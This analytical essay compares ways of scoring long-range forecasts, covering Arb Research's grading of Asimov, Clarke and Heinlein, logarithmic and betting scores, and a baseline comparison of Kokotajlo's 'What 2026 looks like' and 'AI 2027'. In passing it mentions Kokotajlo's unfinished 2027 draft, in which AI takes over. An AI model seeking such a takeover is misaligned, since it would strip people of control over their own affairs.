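Some very different kinds of forecast have had hit rates of 40% to 50%. Karnofsky's *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* reports about 45% for *The Year 2000*, a book of forecasts by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, and about half for the inventor Ray Kurzweil's 1999 predictions about 2009. The State of AI Report looks only one year ahead and does about as well. Writers probably choose claims that seem interesting but still possible, which keeps their hit rates in the middle whatever their skill.

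### How Arb Research graded three science-fiction writers

In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, commissioned the consultancy Arb Research to grade the predictions of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He wanted to know whether thoughtful people could predict technology decades ahead. He chose these three because they were known as the "Big Three" of science fiction, which avoided the usual mistake of studying only people who are famous because their forecasts came true.

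Arb collected 475 files, about a third of the three men's nonfiction, and searched them by hand and with software for predictions. Graders scored each prediction's correctness as 0 if it was clearly wrong, 1 if ambiguous or a near miss, and 2 if clearly right. They also rated its difficulty from 1 to 5 and multiplied the two numbers.

| Difficulty | How the claim looked when the author made it | Credit if right | Credit if wrong |
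|---:|---|---:|---:|
| 1 | Generally known already | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | The consensus of experts | 4 | 0 |
| 3 | Speculative, but in line with a trend | 6 | 0 |
| 4 | Ahead of the trend, or unusually detailed | 8 | 0 |
| 5 | Prescient, with no trend to follow | 10 | 0 |

For example, Clarke wrote in 1986 that the descendants of factory robots would be doing better jobs by 2019, and listed several. Arb graded each job as a separate claim. It marked undersea explorers, heavy-construction workers and crime fighters correct at difficulty 3, for 6 points each, and inspectors of nuclear power plants correct at difficulty 2, for 4 points. It marked "cybernetic companions" wrong. The sentence therefore earned 22 points, partly because of how the graders divided it.

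Asimov's predictions, which looked 36 years ahead on average, averaged 0.82 out of 2 for correctness and 2.50 out of 10 for correctness multiplied by difficulty. Dividing 2.50 by 0.82 gives 3.05, the average difficulty of his predictions weighted by their correctness. His successes were therefore typically speculative but in line with a trend, so a good trend baseline might have matched some of them. A later grader applied the same scale to "What 2026 looks like".

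Karnofsky also published hit rates for all predictions made at least 30 years ahead and for those with a difficulty of 4 or 5. Subtracting the second group from the first gives the results for the easier claims. The table leaves out ambiguous cases.

| Author | Difficulty 1 to 3 | Difficulty 4 or 5 | All |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Asimov | 13 of 31 (42%) | 10 of 21 (48%) | 23 of 52 (44%) |
| Clarke | 115 of 253 (45%) | 14 of 24 (58%) | 129 of 277 (47%) |
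| Heinlein | 18 of 43 (42%) | 1 of 17 (6%) | 19 of 60 (32%) |

The three writers did about equally well on the easier claims. Heinlein's low overall hit rate comes almost entirely from the hard ones, where he was right once in 17 attempts. Reporting separate hit rates for easy and hard claims can therefore reveal a difference that is not visible in a single overall rate, and it requires no multiplier.

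The table also gives a reason to doubt the difficulty ratings. If the ratings reflected how unlikely the claims were, Asimov and Clarke should have been right less often on the hard claims, but they were right more often. This could be chance, because there were so few hard claims, or the two men may have been especially good at them. But some individual ratings look odd. The graders gave difficulty 1, meaning already generally known, to Clarke's prediction of "antideath hormone therapy", and difficulty 2 to flying cars.

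Even judging whether a prediction was correct is partly a matter of opinion. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer had an AI model extract and grade the predictions in one of Asimov's articles. The model extracted 10 of the 14 predictions Arb had identified, and gave 7 of those 10 the same correctness score as Arb. Spicer did not try to automate the difficulty ratings, which he expected to be harder.

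### Why multiplying by difficulty rewards long shots

On Arb's scale, a wrong claim scores zero whatever its difficulty, so there is no penalty for a failed long shot. A claim at difficulty 5 with a 25% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.25 × 10 = 2.5 points. A claim at difficulty 1 with a 95% chance has an expected score of 0.95 × 2 = 1.9. An author who wanted a high score would therefore do better to write the difficulty 5 claim whenever its chance of being right was above 19%.

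Averaging makes this worse. Asimov's average product was 2.50, so adding a correct statement of something generally known, which scores 2 points, would have lowered it. The scale therefore encourages authors to leave out true but unsurprising claims. A hit rate has the opposite problem, because it encourages them to pad a scenario with safe ones.

The scale can also undervalue exceptional foresight, because the multiplier stops at 5. If the grader rates two claims at difficulty 5 and both come true, each earns 10 points, even if one had a 20% chance and the other a 0.1% chance. The expected score is 2 points for the first claim and 0.01 for the second.

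Arb recorded a penalty for wrong claims, which it labelled "embarrassment" in its spreadsheet, but kept it separate from the product. For claims looking 33 years ahead, the penalty was 0.83 at difficulty 1 and 0.45 at difficulty 4, on a scale where the product runs from 0 to 1. If a grader subtracted the penalty, a claim at difficulty 4 with a 25% chance would have an expected score of about −0.14, and a claim at difficulty 1 with a 95% chance would have about +0.15. That would discourage this gamble, but the sizes of the reward and penalty would still be arbitrary, so an author could look for other gambles that would raise the expected score.

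### Betting against the baseline

Seismologists have a similar problem with earthquake predictions that say only yes or no. *Gambling scores in earthquake prediction analysis* treats each prediction as a bet against a reference model, which plays the part of the baseline. *Gambling scores in earthquake prediction analysis* (2010) sets the payoffs so that a forecaster who knows no more than the model should expect to gain nothing. Suppose the baseline gives an event a probability $b$ and the forecaster stakes one point on it. A wrong call loses the point, and a correct one wins

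$$\frac{1-b}{b}$$

A correct call gains 19 points if the baseline's probability $b$ is 5%, but only about 0.05 if $b$ is 95%. A wrong call loses 1 point. When the baseline's probability is accurate, the expected gain is $b \times (1-b)/b - (1-b) = 0$ in both cases, so an author can't raise their expected score just by favoring safe claims or long shots. They gain on average only by choosing events that are more likely than the baseline implies.

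This method suits scenarios because it needs no probability from the author. But one correct call on an unlikely event can outweigh many misses. An author who makes 20 independent claims, each with a true chance of 5%, has about a 26% chance of getting at least two right by luck, which would earn 20 points or more. The score also depends heavily on small differences in the baseline. If the grader gives an event a 2% chance instead of 5%, a correct call earns 49 points instead of 19.

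The baseline should also be independent of the forecasts being graded. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) examines a scoring method in which forecasters bet against one another. With three or more forecasters, a forecast that goes against the average of the others can have a better expected score than the true probabilities. The range of wrong forecasts with this advantage grows with the number of forecasters. The method could therefore lead people to adopt a model that raises needless alarms or misses real dangers. Ranking scenario authors this way would reward them for being contrarian.

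### The logarithmic score relative to a baseline

If the author did state probabilities, a grader can make the penalty for a miss depend on how confident the author was. Let $p$ be the author's probability for an event and $b$ the baseline's. The logarithmic score relative to the baseline is

$$S = \begin{cases} \ln\left(\dfrac{p}{b}\right) & \text{if the event happens} \\[2ex] \ln\left(\dfrac{1-p}{1-b}\right) & \text{if it does not} \end{cases}$$

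A score above zero means the author gave what happened a higher probability than the baseline did. Suppose the author gives an event a 40% chance and the baseline gives it 5%. If the event happens, the score is ln(0.40/0.05) = ln 8, or +2.08. If it does not, the score is ln(0.60/0.95), or −0.46. The author can gain much more than they can lose because they still gave a 60% chance to the event not happening.

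Now suppose that the event's real chance is $q$. The author's expected score is

$$E(S) = q\ln\frac{p}{b} + (1-q)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-b}$$

The slope of this expression with respect to $p$ is $q/p - (1-q)/(1-p)$, which is zero when $p = q$. The expected score is therefore highest when the author states the real chance. The baseline does not appear in the slope, so it affects the author's score but not which probability is best to state. *Scoring Rules*, a post on the Alignment Forum, uses the standard term for such a rule, "strictly proper".

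The next table keeps the baseline at 5% and varies the probability the author states. The last two columns give the expected score if the author has real insight and the true chance is 40%, and if the baseline is right and the true chance is 5%.

| Stated probability | Score if it happens | Score if it does not | Expected score if true chance is 40% | Expected score if true chance is 5% |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
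| 5% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | +1.39 | −0.17 | +0.45 | −0.09 |
| 40% | +2.08 | −0.46 | +0.56 | −0.33 |
| 70% | +2.64 | −1.15 | +0.36 | −0.96 |
| 90% | +2.89 | −2.25 | −0.19 | −1.99 |

An author who knows the true chance is 40% is right to depart from the baseline, but will score worse than the baseline on average if they exaggerate the chance to 90%. An author who departs from the baseline without knowing anything also scores worse on average, and bolder calls lose more. If an author repeatedly gives 40% against a baseline of 5%, the events must happen more than about 18% of the time for the author to beat the baseline overall.

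Safe claims add almost nothing to an author's score. If the baseline already gives an event a 95% chance, an author can gain at most ln(1/0.95), or about 0.05, and only by claiming to be certain. About 40 such claims would add as much as the one correct call at 40%.

Forecasting sites use scores of this kind. One score in Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* compares each forecast with a flat prior, which gives every possible answer the same probability. Metaculus considers that baseline pretty easy to beat. Its Peer score compares a forecaster with everyone else who answered the same question. This helps adjust for difficulty, because a question that was easy for one person was probably easy for the others too.

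But scores relative to other people depend on who chooses the questions. *Scoring Rules* notes that comparison with a community average encourages people to forecast only when they think they know more than the community. A scenario author chooses every claim, so a high relative score would show an advantage over the baseline only on the chosen subjects. The author might do much worse on questions somebody else wrote.

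### Why a scenario needs probabilities first

A grader cannot apply the logarithmic score directly to a scenario that states no probabilities. If the grader treated each statement as certain, the first wrong claim would score ln 0, which is minus infinity, and no number of correct claims could make up for it. A strict no-change baseline gives every change a probability of zero, so the scenario gets an infinite score whenever a change to which it gave a nonzero probability happens. The grader would have to replace the zero with a small probability, and the score would depend on which one, so that a correct claim would score 0.92 higher with a baseline of 2% than with one of 5%.

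A grader might instead assume that the author was equally confident in every claim, but the confidence level assumed can determine whether the total score is positive or negative. Suppose a scenario makes ten claims that the baseline put at 20% each, and five come true. The total score is +2.23 if the grader assumes that the author gave each claim 50%, and −2.88 if the grader assumes 90%.

Spicer goes further and calls objective measures such as the Brier score inappropriate for texts like Asimov's, but still finds subjective ratings informative. That seems right for an old essay with no numbers. If a scenario was published with probabilities, as "AI 2027" was for some quantities, the grader can use the logarithmic score for those claims. For claims without probabilities, betting against a baseline fixed in advance is safer than Arb's product because betting penalizes wrong calls.

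### When a famous success is a bad sign

These scores count an author's failures, but most readers never see a complete list of claims. They hear about one spectacular success and assume its author has unusually good judgement. Denrell and Fang (*Predicting the Next Big Thing*, 2010) argue that correctly predicting an extreme event can be a sign of poor forecasting ability. They support this with a formal model, two laboratory experiments and professional economists' forecasts from a *Wall Street Journal* survey.

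*"Experts" Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky* (Denrell, 2013), an interview in Harvard Business Review, discusses the survey's forecasts of interest rates and inflation. The analyst who correctly predicted the most unusual events, six in all, had the worst overall accuracy. This analyst's forecasts were off by 41.5% on average, compared with 17.4% for the others. Another forecaster, Sung Won Sohn, was one of the few to foresee a rise in inflation. Sohn credited a visit to a Californian jeans maker that couldn't keep up with demand for $250 jeans. In the two previous periods, Sohn had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55.

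Forecasters who overreact to weak evidence make more extreme predictions, so they get more of them right. NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball* adds that people who consider all the available information seldom make extreme predictions, because extreme outcomes are rare.

A hypothetical example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose outcomes are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Two forecasters see the same signal, which equals the outcome plus random noise with the same standard deviation. Since half of the signal's variance is noise, the best forecast is half the signal. The careful forecaster predicts half the signal, and the overreacting forecaster predicts the full signal. An outcome or forecast above 2 counts as extreme.

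| | Careful forecaster | Overreacting forecaster |
|---|---:|---:|
| Mean squared error | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Share of extreme outcomes predicted | 6% | 64% |
| Share of extreme predictions that came true | 61% | 18% |

The overreacting forecaster correctly predicts about ten times as many extreme outcomes and would probably become famous for it, despite having twice the mean squared error. The last row shows the problem most clearly, but readers can work out its figures only if they know about the extreme predictions that failed.

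The survey evidence is limited because it covers only mid-2002 to mid-2005, as a critic on the finance blog Daily Speculations points out. Denrell and Fang counted a forecast as extreme if it was more than 20% above or below the average forecast. They found a correlation of 0.53 between forecasters' average error and how often they made extreme forecasts when the outcome was also extreme. The critic thinks chance alone would produce some of this correlation, because people who often stray far from the average forecast tend to have large errors. This is a fair objection to treating the correlation as a measure of ability, but it doesn't show that one bold success is evidence of good judgement.

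Judging forecasts only when something extreme has happened can make a deliberately bad forecast look good. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) simulated 10,000 outcomes and compared the best possible forecast with an "extremist" one that was always 2.5 units too high. Across all outcomes, the average error was 0.64 for the best forecast and 2.51 for the extremist. Across the highest 5% of outcomes, the extremist did better, with an average error of 1.16 compared with 1.35 for the best forecast. The paper notes that economists who had predicted the 2007–08 financial crisis gained a reputation for superior forecasting after it happened.

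The same danger arises when readers discover a scenario writer through a famous success. If dozens of people publish bold stories, some will be right by luck, and readers will remember those. Heinlein could have looked prophetic to someone who saw only the one hard prediction he got right and none of the 16 he got wrong.

Denrell and Fang's result is less worrying when a grader extracts all of a scenario's claims, because the misses then count too. The result also depends on how accurate the consensus is. In the *Wall Street Journal* survey, the people closest to the consensus were the most accurate, so departing from it was usually a mistake. Informed opinion about AI capabilities in 2021 and 2022 was much less reliable. Superforecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gave an average probability of 9.7% to four AI outcomes that all happened. When the consensus is too cautious,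 a bolder forecaster can also be more accurate, so a correct bold call about AI in those years is weaker evidence of overreaction than a correct bold call about inflation.

Denrell believes that even two successful bold predictions are more likely to be a fluke than a sign of competence. Whether that holds for a scenario writer depends on how many bold predictions the writer made and how unlikely they were. A grader should therefore identify the bold claims before checking any outcomes, then report what share came true.

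## "What 2026 Looks Like" set against its baselines

Kokotajlo posted *What 2026 looks like* on 6 August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. He wrote it for a workshop on detailed histories of the future and meant to continue it until AI had either transformed the world or ended it, but he stopped at 2026. In a later comment on the post, he explained that he had found 2027 hard to write and that AI takes over in his unfinished draft for that year. His median date for advanced AI was then about 2029. The years that people now grade are therefore the least dramatic part of what he expected.

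In the essay's scenario for 2022, several large companies have models trained on images and video as well as text, and people pay for chatbots that are fun but erratic. In 2023 the hype is enormous, the biggest models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train, and revenue can cover that cost in about a year. In 2024 companies refine their models instead of enlarging them, the hype fades, China and the United States fight over chips, and AI-written propaganda spreads. In 2025 it becomes popular to let models run longer before they answer, using what Kokotajlo called bureaucracies, in which several model components pass work to one another. In 2026 AI assistants finally work, the internet has split into ideological territories, and chatbots talk about their feelings in whatever way users reward.

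### An hour of grading

In *Evaluating "What 2026 Looks Like" So Far*, Spicer (2025) extracted the scenario's claims for 2022 to 2024 and graded them for correctness and difficulty on Arb's scale.

| Year | Right | Partly right or unclear | Wrong | Total | Hit rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 9 | 78% |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 10 | 50% |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 16 | 44% |
| All | 19 | 9 | 7 | 35 | 54% |

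The bottom row here is the sum of the yearly rows. Spicer's own bottom row has 8 partial and 6 wrong, so its grades don't add up to 35. Spicer also reports a mean correctness of 1.43, which matches neither version. The yearly rows give 1.34, and a mean of 1.43 would fit 21 right, 8 partial and 6 wrong. Spicer changed several grades after getting feedback, and probably didn't update every figure. The uncertainty is small, because the hit rate is 54% on the yearly rows and 60% on the version that fits the mean.

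The mean of correctness multiplied by difficulty was 3.37 for Kokotajlo and 2.50 for Asimov. Dividing by mean correctness gives an average difficulty of 2.36 for Kokotajlo's successes and 3.05 for Asimov's. Kokotajlo scored higher because he was right more often, even though his correct claims were easier on average. By Spicer's ratings, Kokotajlo's typical success was between expert consensus and a speculative claim in line with a trend. Spicer also points out that the comparison is unfair to Asimov, who was predicting much further ahead.

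Spicer spent about an hour on the grades, relying mostly on intuition, with an occasional quick search. Lifland, who co-wrote "AI 2027" with Kokotajlo, gave feedback but did not check every claim and does not endorse every score.

Some of the best and worst grades are open to dispute. Spicer ranked the prediction that 2024 would bring no substantially bigger models among the most impressive, but Kokotajlo agreed when Clara Collier, interviewing him for Asterisk, said that companies had trained some bigger ones. Spicer thought one of the worst predictions was that the hype would begin to fade in 2024 as chatbots ran out of new users, but a commenter found it completely accurate. Spicer also had OpenAI's o3-mini grade the claims for 2022 and 2023 without web access. Its correctness scores differed from the human ones by an average of 0.75 points, on a scale of only 0 to 2. But it found a prediction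 about the growth of the chatbot market that Spicer had missed, even though the sentence contains the word "predict".

### Ten claims and their rivals

Spicer didn't compare the essay with any simple forecast for the same years, so the next table does this for ten of the essay's claims. The no-change column assumes the world stayed as it was in August 2021, and the trend column extends figures that were public by then. The last column uses a survey if one had a comparable question, and otherwise a dated document or a comment on the essay. One reader, for example, replied to Kokotajlo with a list of forecasts for 2022 to 2026 made in half an hour. Each cell gives the baseline forecast and whether the essay won, tied or lost against it.

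| Claim and its date in the essay | Outcome | No change | Trend | Contemporaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enormous hype about chatbots, 2023 | Happened | Little public interest: won | No data series | ChatGPT's abilities 4 to 10 years away: won |
| Training costs of hundreds of millions of dollars, 2023 | Over $100 million | $10 million: won | $12 million or $6.5 billion: won | Cotra's spending forecast: tied |
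| Revenue covers training costs, 2023 | Happened | Hardly any revenue: won | No data series | Clearly viable by 2022: tied |
| Chip dispute with export controls, 2024 | Happened in 2022 | Existing controls only: won | Further escalation: tied | Tighter controls: tied |
| Longer running time instead of bigger models, 2025 | Largely happened | Immediate answers: won | Ever bigger models: won | Search added, with little gain: won |
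| Diplomacy at expert level, 2025 | Happened in 2022, with a caveat | Only without negotiation: won | No data series | No comparable forecast |
| Surge in AI propaganda, 2024 to 2026 | Smaller than predicted | No surge: lost | No data series | Widely feared: tied |
| Internet split into territories, 2026 | Mostly did not happen | No new split: lost | No data series | Takes longer than five years: lost |
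| Hundreds of millions of regular chatbot users, 2026 | Over a billion | Depends on definition | Depends on definition | No comparable forecast |
| No acceleration of world growth, 2026 | See below | Same growth: tied | Same growth: tied | Same growth: tied |

Anyone who picks ten claims today already knows how they turned out, so the count of wins is only a rough guide, and the individual comparisons are more informative.

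### The size and cost of training runs

Kokotajlo told Asterisk that he got his model sizes by looking at work such as Cotra's and extrapolating how fast companies had been scaling up. Even so, a baseline that extended the obvious trends would have failed badly.

Kokotajlo put the largest training run of 2024 at about 5 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. GPT-3 used about 3 × 10²³ in 2020. If computation had kept growing 11.5-fold a year, OpenAI's fast trend, the largest run of 2024 would have used about 5 × 10²⁷ operations. If it had gone back to doubling every two years, the figure would have been about 10²⁴. In June 2024, Epoch AI's central estimate for the largest run so far was 5 × 10²⁵, the same as Kokotajlo's figure. By that estimate, the fast trend was about 100 times too high and the slow one about 40 times too low.

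The cost figures in the table come from the same two trends, starting from $10 million in 2020 and assuming that a dollar buys a third more computation each year.

Still, Kokotajlo deserves only part of the credit for this margin. Taking the midpoint of the two trends on a logarithmic scale would have given a forecast of about 8 × 10²⁵, within a factor of two of the true value. Cotra had also already published a more careful forecast, which the essay follows closely, though Kokotajlo noted that he expected companies to be willing to spend slightly less than Cotra predicted. Cotra's spending forecast was close, so the essay's advantage over the mechanical trends came largely from choosing the right contemporary forecast to borrow.

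Kokotajlo did go against the obvious trend in model size. GPT-3 had more than 100 times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) as GPT-2, from the year before. The essay's biggest models of 2023 have half a trillion, only about three times as many as GPT-3. When two readers questioned this, Kokotajlo confirmed that he expected growth to slow sharply. The half-hour list has models with ten trillion parameters in 2023. The largest conventional model a major lab had publicly described by then was Google's PaLM, with 540 billion. OpenAI kept GPT-4's size secret, so we can't check every model, but ten trillion was much too high.

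"What 2026 Looks Like" depicts a 2025 in which algorithmic progress has cut the computation needed to train a giant model to a tenth of its 2020 level. The later estimate in Alexander's retrospective implies a 243-fold gain over the same five years.

| Forecast | Improvement, 2020 to 2025 | Miss in doublings | Essay's skill score against it |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No change | None | 7.9 | 0.42 |
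| Cotra's 2020 model | 3.7-fold | 6.0 | 0.24 |
| "What 2026 looks like" | 10-fold | 4.6 | |
| Trend published by Hernandez and Brown | 13-fold | 4.2 | −0.10 |

Kokotajlo was right to expect faster progress than Cotra, but he would have done slightly better by extending the one published measurement without adjusting it. All four forecasts were much too low.

### Chatbots that earn money and take longer to answer

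Spicer also found the claim that revenue would cover training costs especially impressive. Collier agreed that few people were saying this in 2021, and cited OpenAI's annual revenue rate of more than $2 billion at the end of 2023. That is far more than GPT-4 cost to train, although it doesn't mean the company made a profit. Large language models earned very little in 2021, so a no-change baseline fails here. But in the half-hour list, the financial viability of large models becomes obvious in 2022, a year earlier than in the essay. Its author had just read Kokotajlo's version, so the agreement isn't fully independent.

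The best evidence of skill is probably the prediction about how long models would run before answering. In 2021 language models answered straight away, and the most visible trend was towards larger models. Kokotajlo described models that write notes to themselves, now known as chain of thought, and then systems in which several components work on a problem before giving an answer. OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, in September 2024, and such models became standard in 2025. The prediction was not entirely right, because companies kept building bigger models, but neither a forecast of no change nor an extension of the trend in size would have predicted longer reasoning.

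However, the ideas were already in circulation. In February 2021, Laria Reynolds and Kyle McDonell published a paper on prompt programming that recommended getting GPT-3 to split a problem into steps. The half-hour list also includes a prediction that companies would combine large models with search for reasoning tasks by 2024. But its author expected such systems to score only about 40% on the MATH benchmark that year, a level that a Google model passed in 2022. Kokotajlo differed in expecting extra running time to become the main way to improve AI. He told Asterisk that he didn't remember whether other people were working on his "bureaucracies" in 2021.

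On hype, *What 2026 looks like* did much better than the surveys. The 2022 AI Impacts panel had an extra year of information and still put ChatGPT's abilities years away, while Kokotajlo predicted that chatbots would attract paying customers in 2022. If anything, he was too optimistic about their quality at first. After ChatGPT came out, he commented on the scenario that he had expected the public models of December 2022 to be somewhat better than they were.

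### Chips, Diplomacy, users and growth

The essay's prediction of a chip battle between China and the United States was only a modest departure from conditions in August 2021. The two countries had been imposing tariffs on each other since 2018, and the United States had already restricted sales to the Chinese companies Huawei and SMIC. In March 2021, a commission advising the US government on AI had recommended tighter controls on chipmaking equipment. A forecast of "more of the same" would have predicted the event as well as the essay did, and its date more accurately, since Washington imposed broad controls in October 2022. The dispute was still growing in November 2026. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) relays a report in The Verge that Nvidia, which had already stopped selling AI chips to China, had also halted shipments to four countries in Southeast Asia.

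The essay did worse on chip factories. In its scenario, enough new factories open by 2024 to ease the chip shortage, but a second shortage follows in 2026. Spicer counted seven new factories between 2022 and 2024, none of which could make the most advanced chips, and Collier doubted that any had begun production in 2024. By either account the shortage never eased, so the no-change rule beats the essay for 2024 and ties with it for 2026.

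A well-informed person in 2021 had a useful clue about Diplomacy, because Facebook researchers had reported in 2020 that an AI played at human level in the version without negotiation. The remaining problem was conversation, which language models were beginning to handle. Cicero arrived well before the date the essay predicted and finished in the top 10% of players in an online league who had played more than one game. Kokotajlo was also wrong about the game's importance. In the essay, the technology built for Diplomacy leads to the AI assistants of 2026, but companies trained their agents on mathematics, coding and web research instead. He told Asterisk that he should have thought harder about the business side, because processing the images in a video game is expensive and would bring in little revenue.

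The baseline for the claim about users depends on the starting number and on what counts as a chatbot. The day after posting the essay, Kokotajlo added a note saying that chatbots had 10 million active users in China and that analysts expected the world market to grow by about 30% a year. At that rate, 10 million users would become 37 million by 2026, far below the hundreds of millions he forecast. If chatbots already had 100 million users worldwide in 2021, the same rate gives 371 million, which matches his forecast. And if voice assistants count as chatbots, even a forecast of no change would have been right, because Apple had reported in 2018 that people were using Siri on more than half a billion devices. People already used voice assistants for two of the essay's examples of chatbot use, asking whether to wear shorts and ordering toothpaste. The real number is now above a billion, mostly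 because of a kind of chatbot that barely existed in 2021. Kokotajlo deserves credit for expecting that kind of chatbot, but the number of users alone doesn't show that he did.

The essay's forecast for economic growth is the same as the baselines', so it ties with them whatever the outcome. Kokotajlo now thinks he may have slightly underestimated AI's effect on the economy. If so, the baselines have the same error.

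### Propaganda and the divided internet

The clearest failures concern politics. In the essay, governments and campaigns use AI to shape opinion on a large scale by 2024, and by 2026 the internet has split into territories controlled by the Western left, the Western right, China and Russia. Astral Codex Ten concluded that a rise in AI propaganda had failed to materialise. Kokotajlo said in the Asterisk interview that it had happened, but on a smaller scale than he had feared. He added that the true effect could be anywhere from negligible to as large as he had predicted, because the people who run networks of fake accounts don't publish their results. The interview took place before the US midterm elections of November 2026, so it doesn't cover the whole period.

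A forecast of no change would have been better, but most contemporaries would not have made it. Kokotajlo cited a report on language models and disinformation from a Washington research centre, and Collier recalled that many of the bold predictions about AI in 2021 concerned misinformation.

At least one reader predicted the divided internet better than the essay did, objecting in the comments that such a split sounded more like a ten-year change than a one-year change. Kokotajlo partly conceded this at the time, writing that a complete set of right-wing internet services by 2024 was probably too bold. He imagined Mormons building one with its own email and payment systems, but nothing like it appeared. Instead, Elon Musk bought Twitter, and much of the left stayed on it. The Chinese territory of the internet already existed in 2021, so a forecast of no change also gets that right. Russia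 blocked Facebook and Twitter in 2022, which fits the essay better, but it did so because of the invasion of Ukraine, not AI.

Kokotajlo explains that he extended a trend. In 2021, technology companies seemed to be moderating more and more content from a left-wing point of view, and he assumed they would continue with better tools until their opponents left. Instead, the companies became less keen on moderation, and some switched sides. Extrapolation had worked for him on computation, where growth had been measurable for decades, but it misled him about politics.

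In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) finds a similar split across the whole essay, in which the technical forecasts held up but the political and cultural ones mostly did not. Spicer had the same impression in 2025, but Nardo's finding doesn't independently confirm it, because Nardo relies on both Spicer's grading and the Asterisk interview. The chip dispute is an exception to this pattern, and the forecast about chatbots' feelings may be another. In 2021 Kokotajlo expected users to reward chatbots for claiming to have feelings and grievances. In October 2023 he reversed this forecast because he thought a few large companies would manage to keep their chatbots bland. Later, after Anthropic published a constitution for its model Claude, he wondered whether he had been right the first time.

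### Counting the wins

The essay got two of the ten claims wrong. The no-change baseline got seven wrong if we use the narrow definition of a chatbot, which gives the essay a skill score of 1 − 2/7, or 0.71. If we count the baseline as right on the chip dispute and the number of users too, it got five wrong and the score is 0.6. Both scores are good, but as we saw earlier, any scenario that gets more than half its claims of change right will beat this baseline.

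On the four claims that allow a definite comparison, the essay had no errors and the trend baseline had two. The essay's record looks perfect only because the comparison excludes its two failures, propaganda and the divided internet, which had no data series to extend.

Contemporaries took a position on eight of the claims. They made three errors and the essay made two, which gives the essay a skill score of 0.33. The difference comes from the claim about running time, where a lenient grader could call the half-hour list a tie and lower the score to zero. If we assume contemporaries would have denied the two claims they did not address, the score rises to 0.6. This composite baseline is unfairly strong in one respect, because it combines Cotra's view on spending, a commission's view on chips and a reader's view on the internet, and no single person in 2021 is known to have held all three.

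Kokotajlo's remark that he got lucky with the exact years fits the main sequence, in which chatbots, longer reasoning and working assistants all arrived within about a year of his dates. His dates were further off for Diplomacy and for the chip controls, which came more than a year before he predicted. His record would therefore look uneven if graded only on dates, but very good if graded on the order of technical steps.

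### Whether insiders already expected all this

In 2025 Thane Ruthenis, commenting on "What 2026 looks like", raised what may be the most important objection to treating the essay as evidence of foresight. Ruthenis found it astonishing but "AI 2027" very ordinary, a summary of what well-informed people already expected. Perhaps the two seemed different only because Ruthenis had learned so much about AI in the meantime. If so, a smaller group in 2021 might have seen "What 2026 looks like" as the slightly boring default.

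Kokotajlo conceded part of this in his reply. He remembered that the predictions seemed less wild to insiders than to everyone else, and that people he knew at Anthropic and OpenAI told him the predictions seemed about right. He guessed that two-thirds of the reason "AI 2027" looked more ordinary was that Ruthenis knew more, and one-third was that the newer scenario was more cautious. He was recalling these reactions about four years later, and hindsight may have distorted his memory, so his account is worth checking against what people wrote at the time.

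Some of that writing supports the objection. In 2020 the independent writer Gwern Branwen argued in "The Scaling Hypothesis" that training ever larger networks on more data would keep producing new abilities, and that most of the field had failed to notice. Anyone who accepted this would have expected much better chatbots within a few years. One commenter called "What 2026 Looks Like" really plausible given the pace of the previous decade. Kokotajlo also thanked many people who had discussed the ideas with him or read drafts, including everyone at the workshop, so the essay partly records what an informed group believed.

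The half-hour list is better evidence because we can grade it. Its author correctly predicted that research models would use browsers in 2022, and that in 2023, the year of GPT-4, models would be able to pass the multiple-choice part of the US bar exam. The author also predicted Elon Musk's return to AI development in 2023, when he founded xAI. None of these predictions is in the essay. But the list's estimates were much too high for model size and much too low for mathematics. Two informed people writing at about the same time therefore disagreed about some of the most basic quantities, so Kokotajlo had no single default to copy.

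Agreeing with a forecast after reading it is also much weaker evidence of skill than making it. Kokotajlo complained that many readers who thought advanced AI was more than 20 years away had found his story about right, without noticing that the abilities in it implied a much earlier date. One commenter claimed to have known for years that machine learning progress was easy to predict, but wouldn't share the predictions in enough detail for anyone to check. The commenter was right that the essay seriously underestimated algorithmic progress, but an unpublished forecast can't serve as a baseline.

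The evidence suggests that the essay partly repeated what insiders already expected and partly went beyond it. Insiders probably expected better chatbots, bigger training budgets and growing revenue, so Kokotajlo's accuracy on those claims mainly shows that he was listening to the right people. It is harder to find anyone else who had published the full sequence from chatbots to long reasoning to assistants, with dates. Either way, someone outside the field in 2021 would have learned a great deal from the essay, because they couldn't have known which insiders to believe.

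Ruthenis asked whether Kokotajlo's advantage came from making unusually good predictions or from making basic ones about things others were ignoring. Kokotajlo answered that the second is how people make unusually good predictions, and asked how else anyone would do it. That is a reasonable defence of the essay, but it makes the record less useful as a guide to his later forecasts. An advantage that comes from other people's inattention should shrink once they start paying attention, and by 2025 far more people were watching the same trends.

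## "AI 2027" set against its baselines

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published *AI 2027* on 3 April 2025 for readers who already followed AI closely. The scenario follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose AI agents do more and more of its research. The agents take over much of the coding in early 2026 and outperform the best human programmers by March 2027. OpenBrain reaches superintelligence by the end of 2027.

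The team wrote the story one period at a time, then discarded the draft and repeated the process. They say they aimed for predictive accuracy, and they attached numbers to many of the claims. In a later note, they explained that they considered 2027 the most likely year for AGI, but that their median dates were somewhat later. The medians are later because AGI could come much later than 2027 but only a little sooner.

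### How the team grades its own scenario

The team uses a pace multiplier, which measures how fast events have moved relative to the scenario's timetable. A value of 1 means events are on schedule, and 0.5 means they are moving half as fast. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) puts the multiplier at about 0.65 for the period up to the end of 2025.

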